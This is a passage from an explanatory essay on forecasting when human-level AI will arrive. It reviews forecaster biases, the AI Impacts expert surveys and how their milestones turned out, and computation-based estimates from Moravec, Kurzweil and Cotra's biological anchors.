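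A better test compares old and new predictions directly. AI Impacts found that predictions made before 2000 and those made from 2000 onwards were similarly spread in how far away they placed human-level AI, differing by no more than about 15 percentage points at any distance into the future. The correlation between the year of a prediction and the number of years until its predicted date was only 0.13. These results are consistent with the saying, but most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so they provide little evidence of how forecasts have changed since the 1950s.

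All six predictions from before 1980 allowed less than 30 years, the median for the whole collection. If half of all predictions are that short, the chance that all six would be is (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%. But these were public statements, mostly by enthusiasts, whereas the median answer in Michie's 1972 poll was fifty years. Forecasts have therefore grown longer since then compared with the early statements, but shorter compared with the early poll.

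### The Maes-Garreau law

Some also suspect that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from dying. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007, after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau.

Armstrong and Sotala found 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the predictor would live. If the law held, most of the predicted dates should fall close to the predictor's expected year of death. Only 12, or 22%, fell within five years of it.

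AI Impacts tested the law by comparing people's ages with their predictions. Under the law, a 30-year-old would typically predict AI in about fifty years and a 70-year-old in about ten, but the correlation between age and predicted time to AI was −0.017, practically zero. Both results are strong evidence against the law as Kelly stated it. They don't exclude a milder kind of wishful thinking, in which people of every age prefer dates they have a good chance of living to see.

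### Whose predictions get into the collection?

Even the cleaned-up data come from a narrow set of people. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 individual forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Members of a close circle read and persuade one another, so ten similar dates from them are much weaker evidence than ten from strangers. A cluster of forecasts at twenty years could partly reflect the shared beliefs of one such circle in the late 1990s.

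The people who make forecasts are also self-selected. People who think AI will advance quickly have more reason to make a career of it, and AI researchers who expect general intelligence soon have more reason to work on that. AI researchers would then give earlier dates than a random group of people who knew as much about the subject.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates the effect of selection bias from the gap of roughly two decades between the forecasts of AGI researchers and those of other AI researchers. This gap is an upper limit, because some of it may come from real expertise and some from excessive pessimism among those who chose other subjects. AI Impacts' summary of the research nevertheless gives "around two decades" as the difference that selection makes. Adding twenty years to every AGI researcher's forecast would probably overcorrect.

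Predictions of early dates are also more likely to be published. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* suggests several reasons. Writers prefer to say something surprising, and people who expect AI in ten years worry about it more than people who expect it in a hundred. Suppose ten people write books about life in 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, while the others will describe a world without it, so their predictions will never appear in a list of AI predictions.

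Collectors can make this worse by leaving out predictions that something won't happen. The futurist Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The original collection recorded Kurzweil's side as a prediction but left out Kapor's, which was equally a forecast.

To estimate the size of the publication effect, AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, who gave forecasts because they were asked. In seven comparisons, three surveys had medians 7 to 23 years later than the statements, one had a median two years earlier, and three fell within the range of the statements. AI Impacts puts the typical difference at less than a decade on one page and "on the order of a decade" on another. The comparison is rough, partly because Kruel's interviews are in both groups, but it gives some reason to trust a survey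 over a list of public statements.

### What would a constant distance prove?

The predicted distance to AGI has changed a great deal since these studies. According to Sarma and colleagues, the Metaculus median moved from about 2070 in 2020 (fifty years away) to about 2033 in early 2026 (seven years away). *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, reports that every group of forecasters it examined had shortened its estimates in recent years. Some forecasts still fit the saying. The conditional median from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel was 2050, which was 24 years away in 2026.

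If forecasters had predicted human-level AI in twenty years at every date since 1950, they might have been ignoring everything that happened in the meantime. AI Impacts considers such a pattern some evidence against them, but weaker than it looks, because anyone who gives AI the same chance of arriving in every future year will always predict the same wait.

A forecaster needs some new reason to keep predicting indefinitely that human-level AI is twenty years away. Suppose Anna's median estimate is always twenty years away. On her own figures, the chance of waiting sixty years without human-level AI is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or one in eight. After such a wait, she should suspect that she set the yearly chance of its arrival too high and lengthen her estimate, unless she has also seen enough progress to make up for the wait.

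Even if human-level AI had always been predicted to be twenty years away, the latest forecast could still be right. If human-level AI arrives in 2045, someone who has said "twenty years" every year since 1950 will have been right in 2025 and wrong in all the other years. The 2025 forecast would have sounded the same as the 75 before it, so a listener could have distinguished it only by the reasons behind it.

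## What have surveys of AI researchers predicted, and how did their milestones turn out?

Surveys avoid part of the selection bias in published forecasts because they include researchers who would never have announced a date on their own. Michie's 1972 poll had sixty-seven respondents. Since 2012, organisers have collected answers from several thousand people, mostly by writing to everyone who had recently published at leading AI conferences.

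### The surveys and their dates

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Target | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170, from two conferences, a Greek AI association and a list of much-cited authors | 31% | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 authors from two conferences | 21% | HLMI | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 296, mostly authors from the same two conferences | About 17% | Better than the median worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
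| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 authors from the same two conferences | 17% | HLMI | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 authors from five conferences and a journal | 15% | HLMI | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 authors from the same six venues | 10% | HLMI | 2042 |

The first row does not show that researchers became more pessimistic between 2013 and 2016. Müller and Bostrom's target was much easier to meet than HLMI, and about two thirds of their respondents came from two conferences, one of them devoted to AGI. People who attend such a conference probably expect AGI sooner than other AI researchers.

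The four AI Impacts surveys are easier to compare because they used the same definition. The predicted date barely moved from 2016 to 2022, then moved eighteen years earlier in about two and a half years. Most of that change happened between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Respondents who had learned nothing new would have moved their dates slightly later, as Marta did, so the actual respondents must have seen something that changed their minds.

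The 2023 survey also drew on four extra venues, but Grace and colleagues found that authors from the old and new venues held similar opinions. Opinions differed more by where respondents had studied. Those who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI eleven years earlier than everyone else, so surveying more of them could produce an earlier date.

AI Impacts did not publish the results of its December 2024 survey until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but the 2023 survey was larger. The organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies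 are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues that supplied the addresses.

Nine out of ten people invited to the 2024 survey did not respond. In 2023 Grace and colleagues compared response rates across groups of researchers and found them mostly similar. This makes a badly skewed sample less likely, but people with strong views about the future of AI may still have been more willing to answer.

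Unlike the other organisers, Zhang and colleagues asked some of the 2016 respondents again. Their combined date was 2062 in 2016 and 2076 in 2019, a shift of fourteen years in the opposite direction from the later surveys. The group was small and the change was not statistically significant, so it may have been due to chance.

A much smaller poll suggests that some researchers have shortened their timelines further since 2024. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had written AI papers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including ones it was not trained for. About 22% said such a system already existed, and another 44% expected one within five years, but 52% thought AGI needed a fundamental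 breakthrough. Because the definition is much weaker than HLMI and the sample is small, the poll can't be used to estimate how far the 2042 date would move today.

### How a median date is built

In the AI Impacts surveys, the organisers fitted a curve to each respondent's three answers, then averaged the probabilities on all the curves for each year. The 50% dates of 2047 and 2042 are the years in which that average reaches 50%, and few respondents named either one.

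Suppose three researchers give HLMI a 95%, 45% and 10% chance of arriving by 2047. The average is 50%, so 2047 becomes the combined date, although one researcher is nearly sure HLMI will arrive by then and another is nearly sure it won't.

Averaging the years would let a few extreme answers dominate the result. When asked in 2023 how many years it would be before full automation of labour was as likely as not, respondents gave a median answer of 70 years and a mean of about 784,000.

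*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 data to see which of the analysts' choices affected the results, and found that the shape of the fitted curves mattered very little. Grace and colleagues had used a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve with two adjustable numbers, which usually can't match a respondent's three answers exactly. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski used curves that matched every answer, the combined forecast hardly changed.

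The method of combining people's forecasts mattered more. Adamczewski took the median probability for each year instead of the average. If five people give 1%, 2%, 5%, 40% and 90% for some year, the average is about 28% but the median is 5%. The median gives lower probabilities for early years and higher ones for late years, so the combined forecast looks more certain. Adamczewski preferred this method mainly for convenience and had very little confidence that it was better.

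His largest change was to pool the answers about HLMI with those about full automation of labour, since he regarded them as two versions of one question. The pooled forecast gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Pooling accounted for nearly all of the shift in the 50% date from 2047 to 2073, because his other changes barely altered the separate medians.

A single date also hides how much researchers disagree. In the pooled data, the middle half of respondents gave anything from a 1% to a 60% chance of automation by 2048. The narrow band around the curve on AI Impacts' charts shows how precisely the survey measured the average, rather than the range of expert opinion. It became narrower in 2023 because more people answered, although they did not agree any more closely.

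### How much the wording matters

In 2023, the half of respondents who gave probabilities put HLMI twice as far away as the half who gave years, and the raw answers show the same pattern. Among those who gave years, the median answer was a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years. Those who gave probabilities put the chance at 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40.

The effect also appears in questions about a single job. AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do everything a retail salesperson does, better and more cheaply. Half the respondents gave years, and about 85% of them expected a 50% chance of this by 2043 or earlier. The other half gave probabilities for set years. If they held the same beliefs, about 85% of them should have given at least a 50% chance by 2043, but their median answer was only 50%.

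The gap between the forecasts for HLMI and for full automation of labour is even larger. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that the organisers put the two questions to different people, so no respondent contradicted themselves by giving both dates. In 2023, 1,714 respondents answered about HLMI and 774 about full automation. The questions were assigned at random, so the two groups should have held much the same beliefs.

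| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the predicted date for full automation moved 28 years later, while the predicted date for HLMI moved one year earlier. It is hard to think of any news about AI that would justify both changes.

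Grace and colleagues suggest several possible causes besides confusion with adoption. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that no major disruption would interrupt science. People may also picture physical work when they think about occupations but not when they think about tasks. And before the question about full automation, respondents had to consider four particular jobs and then name an occupation that machines would take over among the last. Anyone who has just imagined a robot surgeon may find full automation more remote. (Sarma and colleagues make the gap look less strange than it is, because they attach Müller and Bostrom's weaker definition of HLMI to the AI Impacts result.)

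Articles that give a date from the survey usually give only the earlier one, for HLMI. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and 13 gave neither.

Most respondents probably worked out a date while filling in the questionnaire, and the wording affected which considerations came to mind. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion on the subject "undefined or unstable". The answers about narrower tasks support this. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier, but the dates for 32 narrower tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. If people had based their HLMI forecasts on their forecasts for tasks, the two should have moved more closely together.

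Changes between surveys are more reliable than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts repeated the same questions and any bias from the wording should affect each survey in a similar way. In 2023 even the respondents who supplied probabilities put HLMI 34 years away, sooner than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast. Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Extending that rate of progress gave a median of 19 years, not far from the 24 years that people gave when asked about HLMI directly. So researchers did come to expect HLMI sooner, but the 2042 forecast could be off by more than two decades.

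### Milestones that have come due

Survey respondents also predicted when narrower tasks would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do them within a year if it chose to. Some of those forecasts can now be scored.

| Task | 50% date in the 2016 survey | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python programs from a description | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex did this in 2021 | Early |
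| Write a high-school history essay that earns high marks | 2026 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do this by 2023 | Early |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates | 2050 | In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a score of 118 out of 120 on the previous year's problems | Early |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | The program Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019 | On time |
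| Beat the best human players at *Angry Birds* | 2019 | People still won the annual contest against programs that year | Late |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | 2022 | Robots began to fold mixed laundry convincingly in about 2024, but slowly | Late |
| Beat the best *StarCraft II* players using only video of the screen | 2022 | AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019, but read data directly from the game | Unclear |

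The table omits Go because the forecast is not due until about 2034. The survey asked when a program would beat the best players after practising on only as many games as they had played. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, shortly before the survey, so people sometimes cite the forecast as a spectacular failure. But AlphaGo had learned from millions of games, far more than anyone could play in a lifetime.

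Forecasts about songs are also hard to score. Respondents in 2016 expected AI to compose a hit for the American Top 40 by about 2027, and those in 2023 gave at least an even chance that AI would produce a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's new work by 2028. In April 2023 many listeners took "Heart on My Sleeve" for a real song by Drake and the Weeknd, but a person had written and performed it and used AI only to imitate their voices. The song forecasts are not yet due, and neither is the 2016 forecast that machines would be able to drive a lorry by 2027.

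Several of these verdicts could be disputed. AI Impacts described each task in a sentence or two but did not appoint anyone to decide when a system had done it. Verdicts that a milestone came late are especially uncertain, because a task can be "feasible" before any laboratory has a reason to try it. For example, a program that beat the best *StarCraft* players from video might have been feasible by 2022 even if no laboratory tried to build one.

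The table also over-represents milestones that arrived early. A forecast for 2050 can be scored in 2026 only if the event has already happened, so every such forecast in the table must have been too cautious. The four tasks due by 2022 are a fairer sample. One arrived on time, two were late and one is disputed, which suggests that the respondents in 2016 were somewhat too optimistic about the near future. But their forecasts for essays and simple programs, due in 2024 and 2026, were about three years too cautious.

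The milestones that arrived early involved text, code or mathematics, while laundry requires handling objects and *Angry Birds* requires an intuitive sense of how they fall. Michie had warned in the 1970s that people underestimate such physical and perceptual skills. Seven tasks are too few to establish a rule, but respondents still seem to have been wrong in 2023 about the order in which machines would master different kinds of work. They most often named computer and mathematical occupations as among the last that machines would take over, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77.

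Later surveys are a poor guide to whether the earlier ones were right. Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks with the 2016 results and found that the newer respondents gave later dates for 15 of them. But the survey kept asking about tasks that machines had arguably mastered already. Each fitted curve starts at the date of the survey, so the combined 50% date always lies in the future, even for a task a computer did years before. The later dates therefore don't necessarily mean that AI had disappointed researchers.

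### Open mathematical problems

In the 2023 survey, respondents put the 50% date more than ten years away for only six of the 39 tasks, two of them in mathematics. They expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal by about 2045 and to solve "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics", such as a Millennium Prize problem, by about 2050. The Millennium problems are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2023.

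By December 2024 the second date had moved later, to about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Less than two years after that survey, in September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Solving the problem requires either a proof that smooth solutions in three dimensions always stay smooth or an example in which they break down.

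On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts by the same unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A Lean proof can still prove the wrong statement if its authors mistranslated the problem into Lean, but people can check the translation much faster than a long proof. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

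At the end of October, nobody had formally validated the Navier–Stokes solution, and Todd thought validation could take several years. The Clay Institute's rules also require publication and then a wait of at least two years, during which mathematicians must come to accept the result. Todd nevertheless treats the other results as settled, writing that AI "had solved hundreds more important open problems". The headline of the *Economist* article he links to says only that OpenAI claims to have solved them. The claims probably don't all depend on one another, because errors in the unchecked manuscripts wouldn't affect the Lean proofs.

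The survey's forecast may therefore have been too late even if the Navier–Stokes proof is wrong. Respondents were asked about long-standing problems "such as" a Millennium problem, so a correct solution to another old and important problem should count. If one of the checked results qualifies, the combined forecast was off by about 28 years. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most, had given only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

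This failure's implications for the date of HLMI are less clear. In December 2024 researchers put HLMI at 2042, twelve years before they expected AI to solve a famous open problem. The two forecasts are logically consistent, because machines could surpass people at every task and still fail at problems that have defeated everyone. But respondents evidently thought such problems were harder than nearly everything else people do. If they were right, HLMI should be much closer than 2042. The history of chess suggests that research mathematics may instead need less general intelligence than they assumed, in which case a machine could solve famous problems many years before it could fold laundry as fast as a shop assistant.

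## Can the date be calculated from computing power?

The reliability of a survey date depends on the respondents' intuitions. Since the 1970s, a few forecasters have tried to calculate a date instead. The simplest method is to estimate how many operations per second a human brain performs, then project the falling price of computing to find the year when a machine that fast becomes affordable.

### Moravec and the retina

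In the early 1970s Hans Moravec was trying to make a computer see in three dimensions, but his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow to do it in real time. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and only theoretical breakthroughs were missing, as Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. Moravec disagreed. In 1974 he estimated that the brain performs about a trillion (10¹²) operations a second, a million times faster than the computers AI researchers were using. He thought an Apollo-scale programme could reach that speed in about ten years by connecting a million of Intel's new single-chip computers.

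Nobody funded such a programme, and his estimate of the brain went up. In his 1988 book *Mind Children* he gave 10 trillion operations a second, and he expected a $10,000 computer to reach that speed by about 2020 or 2030. (The date of 2010 that some writers attribute to the book was for a supercomputer.)

Ten years later, Moravec raised the figure to 100 trillion instructions a second. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) started from the retina, nervous tissue whose job engineers had learned to imitate. A million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals edges or movement in one patch of the image about ten times a second. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 instructions to compute each such signal, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion, instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which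 gives 100 trillion (10¹⁴).

Moravec predicted that $1,000 computers would reach this speed in the 2020s, and he was roughly right. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for $1,599, performs about 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second. But a computer with this card doesn't have human-level intelligence. Moravec allowed for a delay, and in *Rise of the Robots* he expected robots to start rivalling human intelligence only by 2050.

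Moravec was wrong about which computers would be used first to pursue human-level AI. The best supercomputers of 1998 already had within a factor of a hundred of the computing power he thought was needed, but he didn't expect anyone to tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available. Yet he pointed out in the same paper that a large computer could do the learning once and its owners could then copy the result into any number of robots. For that reason, AI companies now spend far more than twenty million dollars on training a single model.

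### Kurzweil's dates

Ray Kurzweil counted connections between neurons instead. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, or 200 times Moravec's figure. He expected a computer costing $4,000 in 1999 dollars to match this by 2019. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), on the blog Future and Cosmos, compared his prediction with a desktop computer that cost over $10,000 and performed 11 trillion operations a second, about 1,800 times too slow. A graphics card would have been a fairer comparison, but it too would have fallen far short.

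In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil lowered his brain estimate to 10¹⁶. He predicted human-level AI by 2029 and a "singularity", when machine intelligence would vastly exceed that of all humanity, in 2045. Neither date has passed, but the 1999 book contained well over two hundred checkable statements about 2009 and 2019, and volunteers have graded them. Armstrong and colleagues organised the first grading and counted a statement about 2009 as true if it had come true by 2011. Armstrong later ran a second grading, of the 2019 statements, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results.

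| Year predicted | Statements | Volunteers | True | Weakly true | Undecided | Weakly false | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 172 | 9 | 27% | 15% | 11% | 14% | 32% |
| 2019 | 105 | 34 | 12% | 12% | 10% | 15% | 52% |

The volunteers judged predictions favourably 42% of the time for 2009 and 24% for 2019. Kurzweil rated his own predictions much higher. In one assessment, he counted 127 of 147 predictions for 2009 as correct, or 86%. Some of this gap may arise because graders read the same text differently. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out that they can split a passage into more or fewer predictions, and can take "X is Y" to mean always or only sometimes. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless thought that Kurzweil made poor use of feedback, and that his trend lines deserved more trust than his judgement.

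A hit rate also depends on how bold the predictions were. Of Kurzweil's statements about 2019, the volunteers gave the highest accuracy rating to the one saying that a human underclass would still be an issue. They unanimously rejected five statements, all about virtual reality, such as phone calls with convincing three-dimensional images. Most of the statements concerned products and habits, so the gradings mainly test whether Kurzweil could predict what people would do with cheap computing, and are only weak evidence about his date for human-level AI.

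### Biological anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil asked how fast a computer must be to *run* a mind. A modern AI system must first learn from enormous numbers of examples, and this training takes far more computation than a single use of the finished system. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated the computation needed to train transformative AI ("TAI"), meaning AI that speeds up economic growth tenfold. She measured it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as a multiplication.

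Nobody knows how much training such a system needs, so Cotra used six comparisons, or anchors. Three come from biology directly:

- The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. At Cotra's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, a billion seconds (32 years) comes to 10²⁴ FLOP.
- The evolution anchor is the computation of all the nervous systems in the history of animal life, well over 10⁴⁰ FLOP. Nearly all of it took place in nematode worms.
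- The genome anchor assumes that a model needs about as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as the human genome has bytes.

The other three, to which she gave the most weight, assume a neural network like those of 2020, scaled up until it does about as much computation as a brain. Their formula is:

Training computation = *F* × *H* × *KP*^α

Here *F* is the computation the model performs in each second of its own experience. Cotra set it at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her estimate for the brain, because human designs are probably less efficient. *P* is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10¹⁴. *K* and α describe how the number of training examples needed grows with the size of the model, which is about 22 trillion examples with her central estimates. *H*, the effective horizon, is how many seconds of experience go into each example before the model gets useful feedback.

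If *H* is 30 seconds, the formula gives 10¹⁶ × 30 × 2.2 × 10¹³, or about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If *H* is a year, the result is a million times larger. Cotra called *H* her biggest source of uncertainty. A customer-service model can learn mostly from short stretches of conversation, but skills such as planning a career may require feedback over years, just as natural selection took whole generations to improve the human brain. She therefore used short, medium and long horizons as separate anchors, with central estimates ranging from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP.

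Cotra divided 90% of her probability among the six anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were too low. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that the resulting distribution covers more than 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Cotra then used trends in hardware prices, willingness to spend, and the efficiency of algorithms to forecast how much computation a developer could afford in each year. Better algorithms get the same result with fewer operations, so she counted them as extra computation. The product of the three trends is "effective" computation.

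The chance that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is the share of the distribution below that year's budget. *Biological Anchors* (2022), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives this chance as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### An example with numbers

Suppose transformative AI requires 10³⁴ FLOP, and the largest training run in 2020 used 3 × 10²³, roughly what OpenAI used for GPT-3. The requirement is then 33 billion times the starting budget. If effective computation grows 2.5-fold each year, the wait is

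log(3.3 × 10¹⁰) ÷ log(2.5) = 10.5 ÷ 0.40 ≈ 26 years,

and the crossing year is 2046. If the true requirement is ten times larger, the date moves only to 2049, and if it is ten times smaller, to 2044. This is why Moravec and Kurzweil could disagree 200-fold about the brain and still give similar dates. An error in the growth rate matters much more, because it compounds every year. At fivefold growth the wait would be 15 years.

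### Cotra's 2022 revision

Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) moved her median forecast from about 2050 to 2040. She raised her probability of arrival by 2036 from 15% to 35% and put the probability by 2050 at 60%.

Her most important reason for the revision was that she now thought automating most of the work of AI research would be enough. She had previously pictured a system that could do almost everything remote workers do, particularly scientific research. If people would need ten years to build an automated scientist, AI tools that made AI research ten times faster would cut that to one year. Programming also provides quick feedback, which made short training horizons look more plausible. Much of the revision therefore came from rethinking what the system had to do, and new measurements played a smaller part.

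Some evidence suggested a later date. DeepMind's Chinchilla study had found that training data should grow in proportion to the number of parameters, faster than Cotra had assumed, which raised the computing power needed to train a brain-sized model. She was also surprised that companies had made so few useful products out of language models, though OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year.

Cotra's new probabilities rise by almost four percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040 and then by only one a year until 2050, which several readers found odd. She replied that spending was growing quickly because it had started low. If tens of billions of dollars had not produced transformative AI by the 2040s, she argued, developers could not keep multiplying their budgets, so each further year would add less to the chance of success.

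### How the inputs turned out

The three trends can be checked without waiting for transformative AI. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), also on Astral Codex Ten, concludes that Cotra came close on spending and hardware prices, and so roughly foresaw the huge data centres of the mid-2020s. Her estimate for algorithms was far too low, since she expected their efficiency to improve by about 30% a year and it tripled every year.

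Her estimate relied mainly on one study of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match a program called AlexNet fell 44-fold, or by half every 16 months. Cotra suspected that progress towards transformative AI would be slower, since researchers can't aim at it as directly as at a simple benchmark, so she assumed a halving time of about two and a half years. Tripling efficiency every year means halving the computation needed every seven or eight months, so even a 16-month halving time would have been too slow. According to the blog, efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks, where researchers have more left to discover, and AlexNet's task was easy. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this trend than on any other main part of the model.

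The best measurements come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. John Crox used them in *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) to check a successor to Cotra's model, which Tom Davidson published in 2023 and which also simulates AI speeding up AI research. On Epoch AI's figures, spending on training grew about 2.5-fold a year and each dollar bought 35% to 60% more computation. Developers also ran their training for longer, which probably explains why the total grew four- to fivefold. With algorithms improving threefold, effective computation grew about twelvefold a year, where Davidson's model had assumed 2.5-fold. (Astral Codex Ten gives 10.7-fold for the actual growth and 3.6-fold for the forecast. The second figure looks like a slip, since the same post also gives 3.6 as the actual growth in raw computation.)

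At twelvefold growth a year, the example above crosses 10³⁴ FLOP in 2030 instead of 2046, and a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by only eleven months. But the growth can't continue for long. Crox estimated that after about 2030, each new generation of models would need data centres costing hundreds of billions of dollars, and about as much again to serve customers. If transformative AI needs much more than 10³⁴ FLOP, it could still be decades away.

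Astral Codex Ten argues that correcting the algorithmic trend alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones, and that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. But in Crox's update of the model, Epoch AI's growth rates alone moved the date for full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. To reach late 2028, Crox also assumed that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. That assumption cut the computing requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, and he admitted that such estimates were hard to ground in data. His date of 2030 is the mean of three scenarios, which put full automation in 2026, in 2027 or 2028, and in 2035.

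The blog also calls Cotra's date about twenty years too late. AGI had not arrived when the blog made this claim, so the claim compares her forecast with newer forecasts rather than with an outcome. Her growth rate for algorithms was clearly wrong, but 2052 could still be closer to the actual date than 2030.

### Is computation enough?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute, rejected the whole method. He argued that a fast enough computer is useless to someone who doesn't know how to program it, and he expected the first AGI to depend on a new idea that no trend in efficiency would capture. McCarthy had said much the same to Moravec. Yet Yudkowsky expected AGI sooner than Cotra did, because he thought that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first.

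Since 2020, developers have improved their systems largely by training similar kinds of neural network with more computation, and the gains have been fairly predictable. The main change of method came in 2024, when companies began to sell models that reason at length before they answer. According to Astral Codex Ten, this change is too small to be the break Yudkowsky had in mind. This record supports Cotra's view of how AI has progressed so far, but it can't show that the same methods will lead to AGI. Yudkowsky was probably right that a median of 2050 was too late, because AGI could come early in two ways and Cotra's model included only one.

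### Are the anchors arbitrary?

There is no obvious reason why training a neural network should take as much computation as the evolution of worms, or as little as a childhood. The lifetime anchor has already proved not to be enough for current methods. Meta trained Llama 3.1 in 2024 with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, forty times the 10²⁴ of a human upbringing, and the model was not transformative.

Another weakness of Cotra's framework is that the Chinchilla study pushed its date for AGI back. The study showed developers how to train a better model with the same computation, which ought to bring AGI closer. But the framework fixes the model's size by analogy with the brain, and that size is used to estimate how much data the model should have. One commenter on Cotra's update objected that nobody has to build a brain-sized model if a smaller one with more data works as well.

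Astral Codex Ten replies that the strange anchors hardly affect the result, because the highest and lowest cancel out and keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same date. The blog also argues that the shortest horizon is now ruled out, since AI systems can do tasks that take people hours and still aren't AGI. But this confuses the length of the jobs a finished system can do with Cotra's horizon, which is the amount of experience behind each training example. If developers can train a model mostly on short examples and it then completes long jobs, the short-horizon anchor becomes more plausible.

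### What use is a range of twenty orders of magnitude?

Holden Karnofsky, who had commissioned work like Cotra's as a head of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* on his blog Cold Takes, he defended the method as a way to set limits on the date. He argued that if developers could afford even very wasteful ways of training a mind before 2100, then transformative AI this century is likely, whichever anchor is closest to the truth.

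The limits still depend on the trends. A blogger who writes as Nostalgebraist complained that the model mostly restated an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. With enough decades of exponential growth, any requirement becomes affordable, including a rerun of evolution. Astral Codex Ten answers that every forecast has background assumptions, and that this one is still useful because it turns them into a date. Cotra also left out events that might halt normal progress, such as a war or strict regulation, which could delay AGI by decades even if her arithmetic is correct.

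Cotra spread the computing requirement over twenty orders of magnitude but used single values for how fast hardware and algorithms improve. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, called the model overconfident for this reason. He also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected. If she had used a range for the rate of algorithmic improvement as well, the model would have given more probability to early dates. Her report gave less than a 10% chance to AGI arriving as early as the typical forecast of 2026.

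## What happened to the prediction that driverless lorries would replace drivers?

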